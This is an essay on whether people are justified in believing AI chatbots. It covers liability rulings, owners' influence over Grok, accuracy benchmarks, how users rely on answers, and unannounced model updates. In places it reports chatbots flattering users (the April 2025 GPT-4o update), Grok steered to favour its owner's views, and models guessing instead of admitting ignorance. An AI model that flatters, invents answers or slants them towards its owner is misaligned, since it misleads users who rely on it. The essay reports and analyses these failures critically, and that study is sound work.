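Companies have not always been willing to answer for what their chatbots say. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was false, as a page the chatbot had linked to made clear, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this a remarkable submission and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

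Such decisions are now more common. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. But an airline with a chatbot on its website is an easy case because it knows its own refund policy, whereas the companies behind general chatbots have to deal with questions on any subject.

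On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, which had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder, the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies, and that none of the linked pages made the connection. German courts had treated search engines as merely pointing to what other people wrote, so search engines were liable only after someone had notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court called the overviews Google's own statements because Google alone controls the system and its algorithms. It also noted that the publishers would otherwise have had no effective remedy, since the websites Google had used as sources hadn't said anything false about them.

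When discussing free speech, the same court observed that an AI's opinion results from an algorithm and doesn't express anyone's conviction. Yet it held Google responsible for a statement that, by the court's own account, nobody believed. Sparrow and Flenady's view allows for this, because the company can take on the commitment that the machine can't.

The ruling is a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes three other German courts that have moved in the same direction under different laws. One of these cases, from Hamm, can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question for Germany.

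American law is less settled. On 24 July 2026, a judge in Delaware allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue his lawsuit against Google, whose earlier chatbot Bard had allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. She hasn't decided whether Google is liable. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge wouldn't rule out, at this early stage, that the chatbot could examine its own programming. But models explain their own answers poorly, so the chatbot's output is weak evidence that Google built in a bias.

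Liability in American defamation law usually depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, which makes little sense for an algorithm. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing the model or failed to correct it after a complaint. In that case, a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might not be liable for a false answer.

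### What "can make mistakes" does

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Such notices helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia on 19 May 2025 (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court rejected Walters's claim for three separate reasons. He hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, he hadn't shown any damage for which he could recover, and a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. The journalist knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings during his research, and had realised that the story was false.

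In Munich, Google similarly argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this, partly because the overview gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The court also remarked that the feature would be much less useful if people generally considered it unreliable. Tedone expects the defence that succeeded in Georgia to become harder to sustain as people trust chatbots more.

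A general notice is only a weak defeater for the woman with the medicines. It tells her that the error rate isn't zero, which she probably knew, but not whether it is one in ten or one in ten thousand. A pharmacist could truthfully put up the same notice, and her customers would still have good reason to believe her because she would remain responsible for her advice. If a company uses the notice to avoid responsibility, it is declining to vouch for the chatbot's answer, and by Sparrow and Flenady's standards its customers then have nobody's assurance that the answer is true. A specific warning, for instance that the chatbot often misses interactions with herbal remedies, would be more useful because it would give the woman a reason to doubt some answers but not others.

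Liability gives people only limited justification for believing a chatbot. In the defamation cases, the law protects the people a false statement is about, and the readers who believed it have no claim. Moffatt did have a claim, because he lost money by acting on what he had read. But even if the woman had a clear right to compensation, she couldn't infer from it whether this particular answer was true. That right would give the company a reason to be careful, which is some evidence of reliability, but the company might respond by making the chatbot refuse to answer or send everyone to a doctor.

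### What control adds

The company that might answer for the chatbot also controls what it says. Boaz Miller and Isaac Record raised this problem for search engines in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (2013). They argue that people have a responsibility to find out, as far as they reasonably can, whether their information is biased or incomplete. A search engine that filters results by a secret method makes this hard. Someone who relies on it is therefore less justified in believing what she finds than if she knew how the filter worked or also consulted other sources.

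For Miller and Record, justification is a matter of degree, so the woman's belief could still be justified enough for many purposes. Its justification also depends on what she can do about the problem. If the manufacturer's leaflet is in the box and takes two minutes to read, she has less excuse for relying on the chatbot alone than someone who has lost the leaflet.

With a chatbot, the user sees even less of what the filter has left out. A search engine usually shows her a list, so she can scroll down to a page that the company ranked low, but a chatbot gives her one answer. As Schneider stresses, one company's idea of what is relevant also reaches every user. A second pharmacist will probably catch the first one's blind spot, but the woman's neighbour, her sister and perhaps her pharmacist may all have picked up the same blind spot from a popular chatbot, and their agreement will look like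 confirmation.

Coeckelbergh describes the result as a loss of epistemic agency, the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. He writes mainly about social media and search. His example is Claire, who grew up among racists and now wants to give up their beliefs. She is free to look at the evidence, but someone may target her with propaganda, she may mostly see posts from people who share her old beliefs, or an AI system may show her a correlation without explaining its causes. Each of these makes her old beliefs easier to keep. He compares this to a supermarket that puts certain products where shoppers will notice them. He also argues that some people and organisations have more power than others to define what counts as true.

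Private control of a chatbot raises a concern about power even if the chatbot is accurate. A company with good intentions and an excellent model would still decide what millions of people see first. Users might be justified in believing what they read and still have too little say in it. Control also threatens justification only if owners use it in ways that make answers less accurate, or if there is a real chance that they will.

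### Grok and its owner

The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to review future changes and monitor Grok around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts.

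Published prompts explained only part of Grok's behaviour. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the war in Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in the prompt. xAI later explained that when someone asked the model for its opinion, it reasoned that it should look up what the company or Musk might have said. The owner's views could therefore affect the answers even if nobody had told the model to consult them.

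Musk has also intervened openly. In the same month, a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and its answer was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day the answer was low birth rates, the *New York Times* reported. The change didn't necessarily make Grok less accurate, since the question has no agreed answer, but it shows how quickly an owner can replace a chatbot's answer with his own opinion for everyone who asks.

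In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its chatbot Grok writes, as a rival to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the two and found that much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, but that articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more than others. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Few people would consider Stormfront a suitable source for an encyclopedia, but other differences from Wikipedia aren't always errors, because Wikipedia's editors have their own biases.

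### Governments and advertisers

Governments, as well as owners, have an interest in what chatbots say. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's app became known in early 2025 for declining to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. In the US, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order lets officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that sells to the government may not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else.

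Advertising is closer to the woman's case, because the makers and sellers of medicines advertise a great deal. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest paid one. It promised that advertisements would not influence answers, would be labelled and kept separate from them, and would not appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. If OpenAI keeps these promises, advertisers have no effect on what the woman reads about her medicines. But she can't check whether commercial interests have affected an answer, even though she can see whether an advertisement is on her screen.

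### Does an owner's interest affect the answer about medicines?

A chatbot owner's interest is an undercutting defeater when there is a real chance it shaped the answer. Someone who asks Grok about Musk, or any chatbot about its maker's rivals, has such a defeater and should check other sources too. A company's ability to change an answer isn't enough on its own. A pharmacist could lie about a medicine, but people reasonably believe her because she has no reason to lie.

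On this view, the woman's belief is fairly safe. No chatbot company gains from telling people that a dangerous combination is harmless, and a death that made the news would cost the company money. The Grokipedia comparison also fits this view, since the differences were greatest on political topics.

The first complication is that a change to a chatbot can affect more topics than intended. Whoever altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 presumably didn't mean it to talk about South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. An instruction to be bolder or to distrust official sources might be aimed at politics but also affect what a chatbot tells people about vaccines or drugs. The second complication is that companies have interests that apply to every topic. They want users to enjoy the conversation and come back, which can lead a chatbot to say yes just to please them. They also want to avoid lawsuits,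 which can lead it to say no unnecessarily.

The known cases may also give too favourable a picture. People noticed the May change because it was so clumsy. A careful, unannounced change that affected only the relevant questions would be much harder to spot. This is a good reason for users to be cautious about topics on which the owner has something to gain, but a weaker reason to doubt answers about medicines, where it is difficult to say what a secret change would achieve.

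### Newspapers and competition

Rich people have long owned newspapers, and readers can still be justified in believing the football results or even the political news they print. In October 2024, Jeff Bezos stopped the *Washington Post*, which he owns, from endorsing Kamala Harris. The paper's journalists reported his decision, and more than 200,000 subscribers cancelled within days, according to NPR. Readers who stayed knew something about the owner's influence and could take it into account.

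This was possible because the paper employs people who will criticise its owner in public, and because rival papers can read every article it prints, since all readers get the same text. A chatbot has no reporters with reputations to protect, and it writes a different answer for each user, so a rival would have to guess which questions to ask. The Munich court nevertheless relied on a comparison with the press. It noted that publishers are liable for a misleading teaser even if the full article is accurate, and applied the same reasoning to an overview with links beneath it.

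Defenders of private chatbots can reply that competition rewards accuracy, since users can switch chatbots in a minute and companies advertise their test scores. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied this argument for news outlets in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, competition between independent owners can reduce bias, and bias is less severe when customers later get independent evidence of what was true. Without such evidence, customers judge a source partly by whether it agrees with them, so even a company that cares only about its reputation has a reason to tell them what they already believe.

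Suppose the woman thinks it 80% likely that her two medicines are safe together. She asks a new chatbot that, for all she knows, is equally likely to be always right or to answer at random. If it says yes, she should raise her estimate that it is always right from 50% to about 62%. If it says no, she should lower it to about 29%. She is reasoning correctly in both cases, but she will trust the chatbot less for warning her, and may cancel her subscription, unless she finds out that the warning was right.

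Competition therefore works best for questions like tomorrow's weather, where everyone soon learns the answer. It works less well for questions about drug interactions, because a patient who feels ill may never find out why. A hospital could test several chatbots on a thousand such questions and buy the most accurate one, but the woman would benefit only if the company gave her the same model.

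## How accurate chatbots are and whether users can tell

Researchers run large tests of this kind, though the best-known ones cover many subjects at once. The leading models now do well on most of them, but how well depends heavily on what the testers count as success.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions come in families of four, whose members differ in wording, objects or layout. The researchers, who all work at Google, built a family around a question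 only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. This selection favours questions that models are bad at, so error rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. One of the smaller models was consistently right on only 18.6% of the question families, although it nearly always got a question right at least once in four tries.

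The stricter figure is about 86% rather than about 97% mostly because a 3% error rate adds up over repeated questions. If each attempt has a 97% chance of success and the attempts are independent, four in a row will all succeed about 89% of the time.

The top five models always succeeded at least once in four tries, so they were able to do the task, but not reliably. If a child counts the mugs correctly on Monday, we expect her to manage it on Tuesday. A chatbot's success is weaker evidence that it will succeed on the next attempt, even when the question has barely changed.

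### When the model does not know

Counting mugs tests perception and care. To test knowledge, the company Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), with questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each model answers each question once, without web search or multiple-choice options. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, so the remaining ones are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot.

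The benchmark is unusual because it penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so on these questions they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and 79% of its answers right, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and declined or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9%.

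A user forms a belief only when the chatbot commits to an answer, so the figure that matters most to her is how often those answers are right. Fable 5.2 committed to an answer on about 91% of the questions and was right on 79% of all questions, so about 87% of the answers it gave were correct.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model answered correctly. It is the percentage of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, instead of declining or answering partially. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), yet only Fable 5.2 gets more of the questions right. By the same formula, Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%.

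Suppose a cautious model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and has a hallucination rate of 4%. It will wrongly answer 4% of the remaining 40%, or 1.6% of all the questions, so when it does answer, it is right about 97% of the time. The woman with the two medicines would hear "I don't know" far more often from this model than from Fable 5.2, but she would have better grounds for believing it when it said yes. A low hallucination rate alone is not enough reason to choose a model, however. The next lowest rate after Google's two models is 8%, and it belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines to answer most of the time.

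Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can't lower the score. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. That threshold is still low for questions about medicines. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a chatbot should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Developers also compete on overall rankings, and the company's main index gives accuracy on this benchmark twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations.

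### What one percentage hides

A model can score well on one kind of task and only moderately on another. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on 1,000 expert-level questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. For these models, clever reasoning is a poor sign of subject knowledge, though people often treat it as one.

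Companies let a model spend more or less computation on a question, which also affects its score. Testers usually quote the result at maximum effort. On the company's overall index, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, so a user who sees the higher score in an advertisement may be using the model at low effort. Factual recall seems to fall less, at least near the top of the range, where Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience drops only from 79% to 77% over the three highest settings.

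Chatbots are weak at interpreting pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Models also scored below 50% on image questions in an earlier factuality benchmark from Google, as Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports. If the woman photographs her two boxes instead of typing the names, the chatbot could misread a label and get wrong a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

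Web search changes the figures more than anything else, as Walters and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Luna showed, but it doesn't help equally everywhere. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a philosophical account of why, using the example sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce this sentence with a calibrated instrument, so the sentence would change if the amount of lead did. A model working only from text might produce the same sentence because reports of that type tend to contain such numbers. The sentence may be true in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to correct it against the facts.

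Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will improve only the tasks for which it supplies a missing connection. Search should help when somebody has written the fact down, and running code should help when the question is how a program behaves. Asking the model several times and comparing its answers should help mainly with consistency. Training on people's ratings should make a model more pleasant to talk to before it makes it more accurate. Reynolds makes these predictions so that researchers can test them, and they fit the woman's case well. Search can find the manufacturer's leaflet, but it can't find out that she took a double dose this morning, because no web page records it.

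Older figures varied just as much. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5-era models without browsing, hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Selective quotation could therefore have made chatbots look either reliable or unreliable.

### Twenty claims in one answer

Most accuracy figures are based on short answers to single questions, but a chatbot's reply to a health question may contain twenty separate claims. If each claim is 98% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one reply in three would then contain at least one mistake. For a 95% chance of a reply with no mistakes, each claim would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right, or roughly one error in 390 claims.

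Errors in real replies are probably not independent. If the chatbot has confused one medicine with another, several claims will be wrong together. This clustering raises the share of flawless replies above 67%, but it also means that flawed replies contain more errors. In the extreme case, 98% of replies would be flawless and the other 2% would be wrong in every claim. The average accuracy per claim is the same either way, so users can't infer from it which pattern to expect.

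The sum also leads to the paradox of the preface, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every sentence in her book and believes each one, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, and both attitudes seem reasonable. Similarly, a user may be justified in believing each of the twenty claims but not in believing that the whole reply is free of error. Whether this matters depends on how she uses the reply. The woman wants only one claim, that the two medicines are safe together, so the right figure for her is 98%. Someone following a twenty-step procedure, where any wrong step ruins the result, should use the 67% chance that every step is right.

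### News and health

Benchmarks use questions with short, agreed answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of how chatbots handle the news, tested something closer to ordinary use. For the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did by far the worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

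An answer could be true and still fail for a missing or misleading source, so the headline figure of 45% isn't an error rate. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. The answers date from the spring of 2025, several generations of models ago, so the percentages are out of date. But chatbots' answers probably still fail more often on sourcing than on accuracy.

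*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,298 British adults one of ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

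Part of the trouble was that people left out symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion when the model offered several. Those three models are old, and a newer one might ask better follow-up questions. But the result makes it hard to infer a user's reliability from a benchmark. The woman's belief also depends on what she types and how she reads the reply, and the chatbot's score doesn't measure either.

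### What makes people more confident

Spot-checks would quickly show her if the chatbot were really bad, but they can't do much to separate a good chatbot from a very good one. Suppose she checks twenty answers and finds no mistakes. By the same calculation as before, the chance of this is 67% if the chatbot is right 98% of the time, and 36% if it is right 95% of the time. Her result favours the more accurate chatbot by less than two to one, although the other makes two and a half times as many errors. As chatbots become more accurate, users also see fewer of their mistakes.

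In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people models' answers to multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' probabilities, which the usual confident prose didn't convey.

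Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied which features of an answer lead people to rely on it. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT on questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. These participants liked explanations, looked for sources, and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. They prepared Theta's replies in advance, varying whether the answer was correct, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it had clickable links.

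Supporting details made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. The details also made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions, which might have revealed mistakes.

By contrast, people relied on a wrong answer less when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation at all. This is encouraging, because readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the finding rests on very few examples, and readers had no such clue in the other nine. Better models probably contradict themselves less, which may make their remaining mistakes harder to catch.

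### Who opens the links?

Links to sources did better in the same experiment. They made people rely less on Theta's incorrect answers and somewhat more on its correct ones, though explanations increased reliance on correct answers more. Of the features that designers can simply add to a chatbot, only links had both effects.

Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the citations were random. That experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), also found that people who opened the citations trusted the answers less, so links seem to protect the people who follow them.

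The two experiments are compatible if enough of Kim and colleagues' participants opened the links. Those participants had been recruited to find the right answer to a hard question, and people at home have less reason to check. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of their visits to the page. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. Some of them presumably wanted only a quick fact, and chatbot users may behave differently from people using a search engine. But Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants using an AI search tool also rarely clicked on sources, even though the questions were medical.

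In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang checked the citations of four AI search engines for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they accompanied. The tools have improved since, but Seo and colleagues still found distortions in 2026. Walters and colleagues found few outright contradictions, but a page can fail to support a sentence, or support only a weaker version of it, without contradicting it. That difference may be dangerous for the woman, because a leaflet that permits the combination "under medical supervision" doesn't exactly contradict the chatbot's yes, but it doesn't support taking both tablets tonight.

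### What a good score gives the user

The reliabilist's case is much stronger than it was when Schneider and Magnus wrote. On hard factual questions, without web search, the best model is now right about 87% of the time when it gives an answer, and Goldman required only a rate well above half. The rate is probably higher for ordinary questions with search. But because of the generality problem, these results support conclusions only about the kinds of question that somebody has tested. If the belief-forming process includes the user, as Bean and colleagues' study suggests it must, reliabilists need tests of people using chatbots, which are much rarer than tests of chatbots alone.

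Internalists can accept the scores as well. If the woman has read that her chatbot gets 98% of such questions right, she can state that as her reason for believing its yes. Some philosophers would find this reason weak. Someone with one of the fifty tickets in a raffle also has a 98% chance of losing, yet many epistemologists deny that he knows before the draw that he will lose, even though it would be sensible to bet on it. Nothing connects his belief with what happens to his particular ticket. Similarly, a score describes the chatbot's answers as a group and doesn't show whether this one is right. The comparison isn't perfect, because a chatbot that has found the right leaflet does have a connection with the facts, but the woman can't tell from the words on her screen whether hers has found it.

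Most users haven't read any accuracy scores. They judge answers by length, detail and the presence of links. In the experiments, those features also raised confidence in wrong answers, except where people had sources and apparently used them. The internalist's complaint therefore applies to users who rely on these features, even if the chatbot is excellent, because the same features would have led them to believe a bad answer.

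A chatbot that said when it didn't know the answer would partly satisfy both sides. It would be wrong less often when it did answer, which is what matters to the reliabilist, and the fact that it answered would give the user some evidence that the answer was right. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), the earlier experiment on medical questions, had 404 people use a fictional AI search engine. Those who saw it express uncertainty in the first person agreed with it less and got more of their own answers right. But users can rely on this signal only if they know which kind of chatbot they are using, because an answer from a model that declines when it is unsure looks the same as one from a model that guesses.

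## Whether evidence about a chatbot survives changes to the model

A user may learn that her chatbot declines to answer when its confidence is low, but the company may replace the model the next week without changing the name. Schneider calls this the challenge of diachronic justification ("diachronic" means over time). Someone may show that a system is reliable, or that experts can explain its answers well enough to satisfy an internalist, but Schneider holds that such a conclusion "cannot, without further study, extend to further 'descendants' of the system".

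Schneider's reason is that the weights of a language model are the program, with no separate set of rules that stays the same when the weights change. A company that updates the weights has therefore, strictly speaking, replaced one system with another, even if the name stays the same. She adds that users and even experts may not notice the replacement, or may not see why it matters, and so may keep relying on the system.

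Magnus, who calls chatbots "moving targets", points out that when a chatbot stops giving a well-known wrong answer, the company may have improved the model in general or only patched that answer. Anyone who rechecks a chatbot should therefore use new questions.

Schneider is right that new weights make a new program, but this alone doesn't show that evidence about the old program is irrelevant to the new one. A company could alter one weight in billions without affecting any answer about medicines. How far the woman with the two medicines can still rely on the old evidence depends on how likely a change is to make such answers less accurate, and by how much.

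For a reliabilist, a user's belief is justified if the new version is as reliable as the old one, even before anyone has studied it, so the challenge is only about whether anyone can tell that it is reliable. For an internalist, the user's past checks remain good reasons to believe the chatbot until she learns that companies change chatbots without notice. She then has a reason to doubt that her checks still apply (an undercutting defeater), but it is a weak one if harmful changes are rare.

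### What can change while the name stays the same

Companies announce some changes, usually by releasing a model with a new name or number. A user who sees the new name at least knows that she did her earlier checks on a different model.

Other changes come without an announcement. The company may retrain a model and keep its name, rewrite its instructions, as xAI did with Grok, or send more questions to a cheaper model. The computers that run the model may develop faults that the company may not know about. Of these, only retraining changes the model's parameters, so Schneider's wording, which refers to a system's parameters, is too narrow to cover her own worry.

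Changes to the web can also make a chatbot less reliable. Schneider imagines a chatbot that is reliable until it begins drawing on pages that other chatbots, or people spreading misinformation, have filled with falsehoods. Other models then train on what it writes, and she fears that this cycle will eventually ruin both the internet and chatbots. A false page can affect a chatbot that searches the web on the day the page appears, even if the model itself hasn't changed. It can affect the model's weights only when the company trains a new version, and the company can try to filter it out first. So far the leading models have become much more accurate on factual questions without search, so the cycle has not had the effect she feared.

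The correct answer can change as well. If a manufacturer discovers a dangerous drug interaction and revises its leaflet, a model that never changed would keep giving a "yes" that was correct last year but is now wrong.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of model changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released openly. In one task, the models were asked to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

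When asked whether a number was prime, the March version of GPT-4 wrote about 640 characters per answer, going through possible divisors. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason and wrote about four characters, nearly always answering that the number wasn't prime.

The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon afterwards, added 500 numbers that were not prime. It found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none. Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. The March version listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without trying them. According to the critique, the update had changed the model's behaviour, which companies regularly adjust with fairly cheap training, but there was no evidence that the model had lost any ability.

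Chen and colleagues then added non-primes of their own, and the fall from 84% to 51% comes from this revised test. The March version did better on these non-primes than on the critics', probably because the critics had chosen numbers without small divisors. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about two thirds of randomly drawn non-primes are even or end in 5, which makes them easy to recognise.

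The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, because it doesn't help her that a different prompt would have produced a better answer. Even according to the critique, users can suffer much the same effect whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour. The example also shows that narrow spot-checks can mislead. Someone who had checked the March version only on primes would have thought it excellent, but after the update it would have failed nearly every question of the same kind.

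Those models are long obsolete, but large shifts still occur. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Two failures in 2025

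On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that flattered them, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test before the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. By then it had made five major updates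 to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name.

This case supports Schneider, and even suggests that she asks for too little. OpenAI had full access to the new version and tested it, but the tests measured the wrong things. The woman's own checks might also have missed the problem. If she tested the chatbot with neutral questions and then asked about her medicines in a way that showed she hoped for a yes, only the answer about her medicines would be worse.

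A few months later, Claude gave worse answers although nobody had changed its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the model. The first, starting on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine adjustment on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes excluded the most probable next word when a model was generating text.

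Anthropic's tests didn't catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, the company opened an investigation late that month, and it was still rolling out one of the fixes in mid-September.

For most of August the faults barely affected the average user, so a published test of Sonnet 4 was still good evidence for most people. But the faults were unevenly spread. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, her follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so she could have had a run of bad answers while someone else using the same model on the same day had none.

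### How often do services change?

The cases that companies describe in public don't show how often chatbots change, but researchers have begun to measure this for endpoints, the services through which other software sends questions to a named model. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and some endpoints report these numbers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent endpoints the letter "x" every hour and looked for lasting shifts in the reported probabilities. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single extra step of training.

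The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate at Fireworks, a company that hosts models, was 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the providers what had happened, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

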